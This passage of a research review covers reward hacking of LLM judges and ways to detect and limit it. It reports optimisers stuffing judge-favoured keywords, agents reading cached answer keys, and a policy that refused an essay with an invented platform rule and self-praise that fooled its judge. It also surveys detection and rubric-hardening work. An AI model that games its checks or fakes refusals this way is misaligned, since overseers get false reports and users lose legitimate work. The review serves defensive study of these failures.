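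*LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) provides similar evidence that such gains can survive a change of judge. It compared ten prompts from its own method with ten from a rival method. The Llama 3.3 judge used during optimisation scored the new method's prompts higher, by 4.68 to 4.50. Judges from other model families then rescored the same outputs, and all of them still scored the new method higher.

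A better average can hide a new kind of mistake. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) optimised the prompt of an agent that researches questions and cites sources. Under the new prompt, the agent put the answer first, which usually helped. But in most of the cases that got worse, the agent gave a specific wrong answer where it had hedged under the old prompt. The agent, the optimiser and the citation judges all used models from one provider, which could inflate the measured gain, according to the paper.

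### A self-improving agent in production

The clearest failure comes from a company's own system, described in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026). For several months, the company ran agents that reviewed contracts, checked legal compliance and rated code, while an optimiser rewrote their prompts to raise their scores. In one compliance task, the judge favoured explanations that contained certain keywords, so the optimiser changed the prompt to make every explanation open with boilerplate full of them. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

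Some failures came from leaked answers or a wrong label rather than the judge's preferences. Agents with access to files found cached answer keys and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% without that access. In another case, a software bug had labelled a contract compliant even though it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge marked this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

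Wahi also tried to improve a judge that rated 54 code directories from 1 to 5. The table shows how often its ratings exactly matched the reference labels over six rounds, and how far off they were on average.

| Round | Change to the judge's prompt | Exact matches | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions of the scores | 44.4% | 0.69 |
| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks in server code | 46.3% | 0.69 |
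| 4 | Step-by-step checks | 44.4% | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for leaks in interface code | 42.6% | 0.72 |
| 6 | Explanation before score | 51.9% | 0.57 |

Wahi's explanation is that a rubric's wording is advice, which a judge may weigh lightly or ignore. In one directory, the judge identified code that silently discarded errors but praised it as defensive, so an instruction to look more carefully wouldn't have helped. Putting the explanation before the score works differently, because the score can then depend on the explanation. When the score comes first, the judge writes the explanation to justify a number it has already given.

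The results are weaker than the percentages suggest. Exact matches ranged from 23 to 25 directories in the first five rounds and reached 28 in the sixth, but each round was run only once. Human engineers labelled only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model calibrated against those engineers labelled the other 39. Rewording didn't produce a large gain here, but the test is too small to show that it can't, or that the new output order would help as much with other judges.

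These failures led Wahi to limit the judge's authority. A proposed change to an agent's prompt, called a patch, must now pass three steps.

1. A program checks the patch mechanically. It rejects a patch that normally makes more than two edits to the instructions, adds more than one example, tells the agent to read files or run commands, or breaks the required output format.
2. An LLM judge reads the patch and decides whether it is clear, concise and likely to work on new cases.
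3. The system applies the patch, reruns the training cases and reverts the change if the pass rate falls.

The judge can reject a patch that passed the mechanical checks, but it can't override a failed check. Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, the system logged 13 rejections or reversals. In six of these, the judge had approved a patch that then lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%.

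The optimiser may revise a rejected patch up to three times, and it keeps a record of the judge's objections. Wahi acknowledges that a patch accepted on the third attempt may be better, or only better at satisfying the judge. The rerun in the third step doesn't fully solve this, because an LLM judge also scores the explanations and free-form answers. A patch that adds keywords the judge rewards would raise the measured pass rate, so the third step would keep it.

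### When the judge sees an earlier failing score

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that several judges became harsher, not more lenient, when told that a text was a revision. Eight models scored 20 texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4.0. In one condition, the judge received only the task, the text and the rubric. In the other, it was also told that the text was a revision, which attempt it was and what an earlier attempt had scored. The researchers chose this earlier score at random from below the pass mark and never changed the text, so the score was not evidence of the text's quality.

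| Judge | Change in average score | Change in pass rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude-4.5-Sonnet | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The two increases are within the margin of error. Gemma-2-9B's pass rate fell more than DeepSeek-R1's even though its scores barely moved, which can happen when many scores lie close to the pass mark. The attempt number may have contributed to the drops, since the researchers didn't test the earlier score on its own.

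Harsher judging would be useful if it affected only bad revisions, but these texts were of moderate to good quality. Suppose an earlier failing score lowers every reply's chance of passing by a quarter. The chance that at least one of ten bad replies passes then falls from 65% to 55%, while a good revision's chance of passing falls from 90% to 68%. The gate becomes slower without becoming more accurate, and an agent whose good work fails may make it worse by rewriting it.

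Kapetanovic and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 recheck messages that a weaker classifier had sorted into compliance categories, with human labels as the reference. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of the classifier's errors without seeing the earlier label and 11.3% when it saw it. For messages that the classifier had sorted correctly, the researchers showed GPT-4.1 a wrong label instead. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without a label, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them.

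Seeing an earlier verdict therefore pulls the judge towards that verdict, rather than making it stricter in general. A judge that sees an earlier pass might well become more lenient, but the scoring experiment didn't test this because it used only failing scores. Telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier verdicts prevented the loss of accuracy on the correctly sorted messages, but it didn't reduce the drop in scores on a text summary. Leaving the earlier verdict out of the judge's prompt avoids the problem.

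Other kinds of history can also inflate a judge's scores. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), a model revised essays over several rounds using a judge's feedback. The judge and human graders gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised ones much higher than people did. The effect was stronger when the judge and the revising model saw the same conversation history, and weaker with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5. The judge in this study could see its own advice and the attempts to follow it, whereas the judges in the newer study saw only a number.

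### Whether the error stays in the model

Selection and training apply similar pressure to a score. According to work cited in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025), best-of-n becomes equivalent to reinforcement learning with a KL constraint in the limit. But selection can return only what the original model writes, and the KL distance from that model can't exceed about 1.8 for n = 16. If a phrase that fools the judge appears in one response per thousand, only 1.6% of groups of 16 will contain it. Selection also leaves the model unchanged, so the effect ends when the developer stops selecting.

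Training has no such limit unless the developer sets one, and it can make the phrase common across all later responses. In an extreme example, *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained a model with GRPO against a faulty verifier, using only 320 sampled responses per run. The share of responses the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five runs showed the same pattern.

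Selection would have done much less damage than training did. Before training, about 44% of the accepted responses were correct. If every prompt had the same rates, picking any accepted response would have raised accuracy from 30.5% to about 44%, however many responses the developer sampled. Training made things worse because the model learned to produce false passes more often, whereas the idealised calculation for a pass mark keeps the ratio of good passes to false ones fixed.

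An optimised prompt lies between the two. Its effects persist and reach every user, but a person can read the prompt and restore the old version. Wahi notes that a prompt's length doesn't limit how far it can move behaviour, because one added line can change most responses. How far behaviour moves is also an unreliable guide to harm. In the five-output example, a simplified stand-in for prompt optimisation kept quality at 0.60 with judge A but lowered it to 0.04 with judge B.

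The effects of these methods also compound when developers combine them. If a new prompt makes the misleading phrase ten times as common, 15% of groups of 16 responses will contain it instead of 1.6%. Training on the selected responses then puts the phrase into the model's weights, so restoring the old prompt no longer removes it.

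## How can a real gain be told from a gain on the rubric?

A real gain should persist when the judge or the criteria change, while a gain on the rubric alone shrinks or disappears. No single test detects every kind of gaming, so developers need to combine several.

| Test | Detects | Costs | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another judge, same rubric | The training judge's mistakes | Calls to a stronger model | Mistakes that both judges make, flaws in the rubric |
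| Other criteria | Flaws in the training rubric | A second set of criteria | Faults that neither set covers |
| Self-internalisation gap | The point where real progress stops | Extra sampling from the policy | Flaws in the rubric |
| Agent that reads training logs | Habits that spread during training | Cents to dollars per run | Changes without a visible pattern |
| Planted failures | Known faults that a gate accepts | Expert time | Faults that nobody planted |
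| Blind comparison by experts | Changes in overall quality | Much more expert time | Rare failures |

### Judges and criteria kept out of training

A second judge that uses the same rubric can expose the training judge's mistakes but not flaws in the rubric. To find those flaws, a developer needs criteria that were not used in training. In the ProRubric experiments, for example, the weighted-sum policy lost half its score on the physicians' consensus criteria.

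*Rubric Dropout* added a second judge and used different criteria for evaluation. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded Qwen's answers to HealthBench-Hard, which has its own physician-written criteria. Both scores rose at first, but the score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini climbed to 72%. In a similar science run, the score from Claude fell 22 points from its peak. Claude costs about 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini, so the researchers could afford it for periodic checks but not for every training response.

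The comparison relies on the direction of the curves, not the size of the gap between them. A judge that is always 10 points too strict lowers its whole curve by 10 points, but this constant error can't make the curve fall while the other one rises. The reference judge's errors might change along with the policy, though, and this comparison alone can't rule that out.

A developer without a second rubric could hold back a few criteria from each training rubric and score them only at checkpoints. The held-back criteria would need to differ from the rest, because the score on a near-duplicate would rise along with the score on the criterion it repeats. Hidden test cases serve the same purpose in programming. In *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking by coding agents, no outright hack passed all the hidden tests on problems with clear requirements. The paper suggests such tests as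 an easy first filter, but warns that they don't always cover everything a program should do. Similarly, if no criterion in a rubric mentions the dose of paracetamol, a reply with a dangerous dose can pass both the training criteria and the held-back ones.

Tests with known answers avoid judge error, but a higher score on them doesn't always mean that a model has gained new skill. Haosen Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen models on school mathematics against judges that didn't see the correct answers. After 50 steps with one of these judges, a model's accuracy had risen by 23 percentage points when its answers were randomly sampled, but by only 3.5 points, which is within the margin of error, when it always chose the most probable next token. The model had mostly become more consistent at giving answers it already favoured. This helps users who receive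 sampled answers, but the model had hardly learned to solve new problems.

### Judges that share the training judge's mistakes

A reference judge from the same model family as the training judge is likely to understate the damage, because it may accept the same bad responses. In the invented example below, true quality falls during training while the training judge gives more and more undeserved credit.

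| Score | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| True quality | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Training judge | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Reference that shares half of its mistakes | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Reference that shares none | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The reference that shares half of the mistakes shows half of the real gap at the end. It also rises from 0.50 to 0.55, so a developer would conclude that the policy was still improving.

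*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) supports the assumption behind this example. When two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or base architecture. The study didn't test reference judges during training, so the conclusion that these judges understate the damage is an inference.

An LLM judge can overlook errors that it would make itself, even if it doesn't favour models from its own family. *BAITBENCH* (2026) tested for such favouritism by having Claude and GPT judges label reward hacking in 1,258 agent runs. Neither judge was clearly more lenient towards agents from its own family.

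Using a different family helps, but only partly. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The standard formula for the equivalent number of independent judges gives

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

The correlation was even stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the confident errors of a cheaper type of judge.

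Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of judges from three model families, but one of them, GPT-5.4, came from OpenAI, as did both training judges. If GPT-5.4 makes the same mistake as the training judge and gives undeserved credit, the exploitation rate doesn't count that credit as undeserved, even when Gemini and Claude both withhold it.

Wang reports a more encouraging result for cross-family checks. A small Llama judge rescored answers marked wrong that had fooled Qwen judges during training. Answers that had fooled the weakest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge. On answers that had fooled the stronger ones, the Llama judge's false-pass rate rose above its normal level by 7% to 36% of the gap between that level and 100%, and some of these were correct answers that the grading program had misread. The Llama judge therefore caught many of the exploits, though mathematics errors may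 be easier to catch than bad advice.

### Comparing the policy with and without the rubric

Running a strong panel at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no judge. It measures how close the policy's normal writing has come to what it writes when given the rubric.

1. The developer puts the rubric in the policy's system prompt and samples 10 responses to each of 300 test prompts.
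2. For each response, the developer computes the average log-probability per token under the same policy, once with the rubric in view and once with only the user's question.
3. The developer subtracts the first figure from the second and averages the differences over all the responses.

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{NK} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \left( \ell_{ij}^{\text{question}} - \ell_{ij}^{\text{rubric}} \right)$$

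Here $N$ is the number of prompts, $K$ is the number of responses per prompt and $\ell$ is the average log-probability. The gap is normally negative because the policy generated these responses with the rubric in context, where they are more probable. With the sign reversed, the gap estimates the KL divergence per token between the policy's output distributions with and without the rubric.

Suppose a reply about warfarin has an average log-probability per token of −0.9 with the rubric and −1.4 without it. The gap is −0.5, so a typical token is 0.61 times as probable without the rubric. The sentence about bleeding risk might account for much of the difference if the policy rarely writes it without the rubric. As the policy learns to include that warning unprompted, the gap moves towards zero. If it instead learns a vague phrase that the judge wrongly credits, the gap stalls or widens, because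 the policy doesn't write that phrase when it has the rubric.

This reasoning works only if the policy keeps writing good responses when given the rubric. In the medical run with the weak judge, those responses had reference scores between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout training, while the policy's normal responses never scored above 0.38.

Across the four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both improve during training will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. In every run, the gap peaked within 100 steps of the reference score's peak. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the end of training, even when the reference score had been falling for some time.

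A developer can therefore use the gap to decide when to stop, by saving checkpoints and going back to the one where the gap was closest to zero. In the weak-judge runs with policies of three sizes, the checkpoint chosen this way would have had a reference score at most 0.13% below that of the best checkpoint. Choosing by the training judge's score would have given a checkpoint 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. The difference between the two methods is small because the reference score declined slowly in these runs.

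The gap can't show whether the rubric itself is flawed. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept moving towards zero until the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's answers when judging without the rubric.

### Dating the onset of hacking from training logs

The self-internalisation gap can show that progress has stopped, but not what the policy has learned to do instead. Wang and colleagues built an agent that searches the training logs for that behaviour, and tested it on the six CHERRL runs in which a policy had learned to exploit an added bias.

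The agent has access to the training step, the prompt, the response, the rubric and the total reward, rescaled to a common range. It doesn't have the clean score or the bonus, and it isn't told which bias to look for. It can read responses, count phrases and run Python code, and it typically starts by comparing early and late responses. If more of the late responses end with "feel free to ask", for example, it measures how common the phrase is at several steps, then searches more closely around the point where the increase begins. Finally, it reports an onset step with supporting evidence.

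The researchers compared this step with the onset they had calculated from the hidden scores using 12 combinations of thresholds. They measured how far the step was from the most frequent result and from the full range of results, counting the second distance as zero if the step fell inside the range. The table adds up each distance over the six runs. Claude Code is a general coding agent, and the fixed monitor judges 16 steps separately, using a preset sample of responses from each.

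| Detector | Steps from the onset | Steps outside the range | Runs missed | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHERRL's agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 120 | 11 | 0 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 198 | 80 | 0 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code with Claude Sonnet | 269 | 86 | 0 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 274 | 224 | 0 | $1.56 |
| Fixed monitor with Qwen3.5-plus | 217 (three runs) | 172 (three runs) | 3 | under $0.01 |

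CHERRL's agent misdated the onset of reward hacking by an average of 20 steps per run. It beat Claude Code with the same underlying model, so its search procedure seems to help. It was less reliable at identifying the cause. In the run where the judge favoured a polite closing, it dated the onset to within seven steps but wrongly attributed the hacking to padding with "meta-commentary".

All six runs contained hacking, so the test didn't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm in a healthy run. The agent also worked from completed logs, so it could compare the start of training with the end, which an agent monitoring a live run couldn't do. The added biases were also easy to recognise. When five of the researchers labelled 120 responses without knowing the training step, at least four agreed on 84% of the labels. A gradual increase in subtle factual errors would be harder to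 find.

### Auditing a gate with planted failures

Planted failures measure how often a gate accepts unsafe responses, which its pass rate can't reveal. For the warfarin question, an audit could work as follows:

1. Take good replies and introduce one fault into each, such as deleting the warning, replacing it with "ask your pharmacist" or recommending ibuprofen with food. Have a clinician confirm that each edited reply should fail.
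2. Mix these with good replies, because a judge that rejects everything would catch every planted failure.
3. Run the judge with the same prompt and settings as in training, as Lyu and colleagues did in their audit.
4. Count the false passes for each kind of fault separately.

The ProRubric experiments used edited answers in a similar way to measure changes in reward, whereas this audit checks whether the gate accepts the response.

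A judge that rejects all 100 planted failures could still have a false-pass rate of up to about 3%, at 95% confidence. If the judge accepts each planted failure independently with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no false passes in $n$ attempts is $(1-p)^n$. With a false-pass rate of 3% and 100 planted failures, this chance is $0.97^{100}$, or about 4.8%. The table shows the highest false-pass rate consistent with different results.

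| Planted failures | No false pass | One false pass |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 14.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

If a judge passes none of $n$ independent planted failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on its false-pass rate is roughly $3/n$. Rewording the same failure adds little evidence. If 100 planted failures are 10 faults in 10 wordings each, and the judge treats every wording of a fault alike, the audit has only 10 independent tests and the limit is about 26%, not 3%.

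Even a rate of 3% can be dangerous for a gate used in training, because training can make the accepted failures much more common.

### Failures that appear only during training

A fixed judge can become much more likely to accept wrong answers during training because the policy's failures change. Wang measured how often judges accepted wrong mathematics answers from a 0.5-billion-parameter policy before training and during steps 101 to 150.

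| Judge | Before training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 27% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16% | 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28% | 76% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 27% | 89% |

An audit based only on the policy's original mistakes would have badly understated the later rates. The experiment used small models and one mathematics test, and the judges answered yes or no without reasoning first, so a stronger judge might deteriorate less.

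An auditor may also have few examples to learn from before training. In Lyu and colleagues' study, only 19 of the untrained policy's 174,760 responses matched any of the 14 tricks studied. The exact wording also matters, because the acceptance rate for a particular phrase could differ from its category's average by up to 67 percentage points. One newer judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accepted a lone "{" as a correct answer 84.7% of the time but almost never accepted anything else on the list, so an audit that omitted that character would have rated the judge nearly perfect.

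Fixing the faults that an audit finds doesn't end the problem. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that the policy had exploited, then repeated the training. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, starting only 10 steps later than in the original training in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

Developers therefore need to repeat the audit during training and include bad responses from the current policy. They should sample its responses at random and have experts label them before anyone looks at the judge's verdicts. If they collected bad responses only from those that passed the gate, the false-pass rate would be 100% however accurate the judge was.

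Each audit also needs some fresh cases, because a developer who adjusts the judge until it passes a fixed set is fitting it to that set. Wahi tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until 80% of its ratings matched the human labels. On the full set of 54, 51.9% of the ratings matched with the same prompt. A model had supplied most of the additional labels, so some of the drop may come from the labels rather than overfitting.

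### What human experts have checked

The most direct test of a rubric-trained model would be for experts to compare its answers with the original model's, without using a rubric or knowing which model wrote which. With 100 pairs of answers, experts would have to prefer one model about 60% of the time for chance to be an unlikely explanation, so detecting a small change in quality would take many more pairs. Rare dangerous answers would still need a separate search.

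Mahmoud and colleagues used experts only to test their judges, with about 3,200 pass-or-fail labels in each field. The experts labelled responses from GPT-4 models, not from the trained policies, so the labels show how well the judges grade ordinary answers but not answers that training has shaped to satisfy a judge. The two researchers who checked CHERRL's clean judge read responses from policies at 24 training steps, but they were not outside experts. They also used the judge's rubric, so their check couldn't reveal flaws in it.

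## What makes rubric scores and gates harder to game?

Developers can change the judge, repair the rubric, vary which criteria count, or limit what the judge sees and decides. Repairing the rubric throughout training kept quality rising over a 300-step run, while scoring a random part of the rubric slowed the decline in quality but didn't stop it. Using a judge that reasons before scoring seemed to prevent the decline, but the best policy trained against it had learned to deceive judges instead of answering the user.

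### Judges that reason before they score

A judge can give a score straight away or write out its reasoning first. To test which works better in training, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small Qwen3 judges to imitate a larger judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Each judge gave a response one overall score from 0 to 9. The non-reasoning judges learned only from the larger judge's scores, while the reasoning judges also learned from its written reasoning. Liu and colleagues then trained three small policies against these judges for up to 1,200 steps and had GPT-OSS-120B score the policies' responses to 1,000 new prompts.

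With the non-reasoning judges, every policy ended up hacking the reward. The training judge's score rose towards 9 while the score from GPT-OSS-120B fell. Using a larger judge delayed the fall, and adding a KL penalty didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges that had 4 or 8 billion parameters, the score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly at first and then steeply after about 700 to 1,000 steps. On their own, these scores would suggest that the reasoning judges had prevented reward hacking.

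In one example, a user asked for a 350-word essay on habits that lead to success. A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, claiming that platform rules forbade it to write essays. It then added a marker suggesting that the response had ended, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. GPT-OSS-120B treated the invented rule as real and suggested a score of 9. The policy used the same strategy consistently across the 100 responses that Liu and colleagues inspected.

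The trick also worked on a judge that wasn't used in training. In the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares each response with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash. The Llama policy scored 89.6% on this section, above the much larger Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It scored only 39.1% on the hard-prompts section, but a similar policy trained with a judge that compares pairs of responses scored 86.2% there. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B both come from OpenAI, so a judge from another developer might have detected the deception.

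The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with GPT-OSS-120B on ordinary responses (1 is perfect agreement) and what happened to its scores during training.

| Training judge | Agreement | GPT-OSS-120B's score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 0.88 | falls |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 0.90 | falls |
| Reasoning, 8B, never shown the larger model's reasoning | 0.86 | falls |
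| Reasoning, 4B | 0.86 | keeps rising |
| Reasoning, 8B | 0.89 | keeps rising |

The judge with the highest agreement used a rubric that GPT-OSS-120B wrote for each prompt, but policies trained against that judge still hacked the reward. A rubric alone therefore doesn't protect a weak judge. This judge gave one overall score, though, so it may have been easier to fool than one that checks each criterion.

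Liu and colleagues conclude that a reasoning judge needs to be trained on GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Another reading is that the small judges picked up its weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a small judge could also exploit GPT-OSS-120B. If so, judges trained without that reasoning had different weaknesses, and GPT-OSS-120B could detect responses that exploited them. This would also explain why longer reasoning led to higher scores from GPT-OSS-120B, though the higher scores don't show that the responses were better.

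Reasoning judges are also expensive. In these experiments, they needed as many GPUs as the training of the policy itself.

### Repairing the rubric during training

A developer can change the rubric during training to close loopholes as the policy finds them. At each training step, *CARE* takes the highest-scoring response to each prompt and compares it with a reference answer that GPT-4.1 wrote in advance. For each criterion the response met, a judge decides whether the response met it in substance, as the reference answer does, or by exploiting the wording. If the judge finds an exploit, it rewrites the criterion or adds a veto criterion that forbids the exploit. Otherwise, it finds the most important difference in quality between the two responses and turns that into a sharper criterion. The focus on top-scoring responses follows from Zhang and colleagues' finding that errors among the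 best responses do the most harm.

One repaired rubric, for a prompt in Arabic, had specified the content but not the language, and the policy replied in a mixture of Arabic, Chinese characters and special symbols. The judge flagged the difference from the reference answer, which was entirely in Arabic, and added a criterion that allowed only Arabic.

Sharpening works on criteria that are too vague. For a question about how music affects plant growth, one criterion required "detailed examples and specific studies", but the judge credited a general discussion that named no studies. The sharpened version required at least two named studies or experiments. A general discussion no longer meets this criterion, but a policy could invent two studies, and a judge that can't look them up might accept them.

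The reference answers matter because the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both scores the responses and looks for exploits. Without a good answer to compare against, it has to detect what it missed when scoring. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.4 reviewed every case where Qwen decided that a response had exploited the rubric. When Qwen had a reference answer, both reviewers agreed with 95.2% of these decisions and both rejected 4.3%. Without one, both agreed with 65.3% and both rejected 17.6%.

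*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) also adds criteria during training, but without a vetted reference answer. It starts from the observation that rubrics describe what a good response contains better than what it should leave out. If a rubric's only criterion is stating that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, a response that does so still gets full marks when it adds an unnecessary remark about acids. The method compares pairs of responses, such as one from the current policy and one from an older copy of it, and turns the differences into new criteria.

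*CARE* tested both approaches on Qwen2.5-7B-Base.

| Rubric | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 2.0 | 81.2 | 62.8 |
| Fixed, plus two general anti-hacking criteria | 2.4 | 82.0 | 64.9 |
| New criteria from pairs of responses | 3.2 | 79.0 | 61.1 |
| Repairs only | 5.3 | 82.9 | 64.4 |
| Sharpening only | 9.3 | 81.1 | 65.2 |
| Repairs and sharpening | 10.7 | 83.9 | 68.5 |

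Criteria drawn from pairs of responses helped on Arena-Hard but did worse than a fixed rubric on the other two tests. *CARE* suggests that such pairs often differ in ways that have little to do with quality. However, these tests were run by researchers with a competing method, and the results may depend on how carefully they tuned this one.

The gains from repairs and sharpening also appear in comparisons with outside responses. The policy's win rate against Qwen3-8B-Thinking, which was not used in training, rose from 16% before training to 52% at step 200 and 69% at step 300. Against the GPT-4.1 reference answers, its win rate rose from 24% at step 100 to 45% at step 300 in each of three runs with different random seeds.

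Each training step took 41% longer than with a fixed rubric. The method also needs at least one trustworthy answer per prompt. *CARE* kept only reference answers that two frontier models both accepted. Such answers are harder to get for questions on which those models are unreliable.

### Attacking the rubric before training

Repairs during training come after the policy has already earned some reward from a loophole. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, try to find the loopholes first. Their method, RubricArmor, repeats four steps for each prompt:

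1. An attacker model writes a response that should meet every criterion but contains a serious fault.
2. The judge scores the response. If it gets full marks, a separate quality check confirms that the fault is real and serious.
3. A repair model revises the rubric so that it detects the fault.
4. The judge scores the response again, and a reviewer checks that the revision hasn't damaged the other criteria. The revision stands only if the response now loses marks and the reviewer approves.

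The process stops after seven rounds, or after three in a row without an accepted revision. In one example, a response correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital's name, so the response gets full marks until a repair adds a check on the location.

Yang and colleagues measured how often a rubric gave the better of two responses the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Accuracy was 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the prompt, 74.0% for Zhang and colleagues' refinement method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. Most of RubricArmor's gain depended on the attacker writing a deliberately flawed response that still got full marks. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible faults, and 72.8% when it wrote responses that met the rubric but had no deliberate fault.

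They then trained three small policies on 2,000 prompts and evaluated each on five measures. RubricArmor did best in 13 of the 15 comparisons, but often by a small margin. It raised Qwen2.5-3B's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the next best method. For the stronger Qwen3-4B, it raised the win rate from 40.0% to 42.4%, compared with 42.2% for the next best method.

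These results provide little direct evidence about reward hacking, because Yang and colleagues didn't track the training reward against a reference score. They point out that the policies kept their advantage after corrections for length and style, which rules out padding as the main cause of that advantage. The method uses one model as attacker, quality checker, repairer and reviewer, so a fault that the model can't recognise will stay in the rubric.

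If the attacker is a different model from the policy, it may also spend its seven rounds on faults that the policy would never produce. Lyu and colleagues found that a policy first exploits loopholes that match what it already tends to write. A developer could reduce this risk by starting the attack from the policy's own responses.

### Scoring a random part of the rubric

A fixed rubric rewards the same trick at every step. *Rubric Dropout* makes this reward less dependable by removing some criteria at random each time, usually 30% or 50% of them, while keeping at least three. All responses to the same prompt are scored on the same criteria, so their scores remain comparable. The change adds no judge calls and takes one line of code.

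The effect on a response depends on how many criteria give it an advantage. Let $\delta_k$ be its verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $w_k$ be the weight. Its lead over the group, before GRPO standardises it, is $u = \sum_k w_k \delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead has

$$\text{mean} = (1-f)\,u \qquad\qquad \text{variance} = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\, \delta_k^2$$

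Suppose all weights are 1 and half the criteria drop out at random. One response leads by 0.8 on a single criterion, and another leads by 0.1 on each of eight. Both have an average lead of 0.4, but the standard deviation is 0.40 for the first and 0.14 for the second. Training therefore gets a noisier signal from a trick that satisfies only one criterion. *Rubric Dropout* offers this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of its results.

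The table shows average scores from Claude Sonnet 4.6 for steps 400 to 600, when the policies trained on the full rubric were already declining. The last column gives the full-rubric policy's best score at any checkpoint.

| Policy and test | Full rubric | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Full rubric, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 31.2 |
| 4B, HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 27.9 |
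| 1.7B, HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| 8B, ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | 67.5 |
| 4B, ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | 63.2 |
| 1.7B, ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | 50.3 |

Dropping criteria raised late scores by up to 3 percentage points on HealthBench-Hard and 7 on ResearchQA, but the policies still declined. On ResearchQA, the 8-billion-parameter policy fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The peak scores were about the same. In every case, stopping the ordinary run at its best checkpoint would have beaten continuing to train while dropping criteria, so the method is most useful when a developer can't tell when to stop.

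In the medical runs, a dropout rate of 60% was too high and did slightly worse than no dropout. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the current responses did worse still, possibly because it increased the pressure on the criteria the policy was learning to game.

Randomly dropping criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates, because one copy can keep rewarding a trick after another has dropped out. If three criteria state the same requirement and each drops out independently half the time, all three drop out together in only 12.5% of steps. Dropping them as a group raises this to 50%. Grouping improved the late scores further in both domains and at all three model sizes.

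A developer should probably exempt safety criteria from dropout. If dropout removes the warning criterion from the headache rubric, the reply without the warning scores 7/7, the same as the complete reply, so that training step doesn't favour the safe one. *Rubric Dropout* didn't test rubrics with vetoes.

### Limiting what the judge sees and decides

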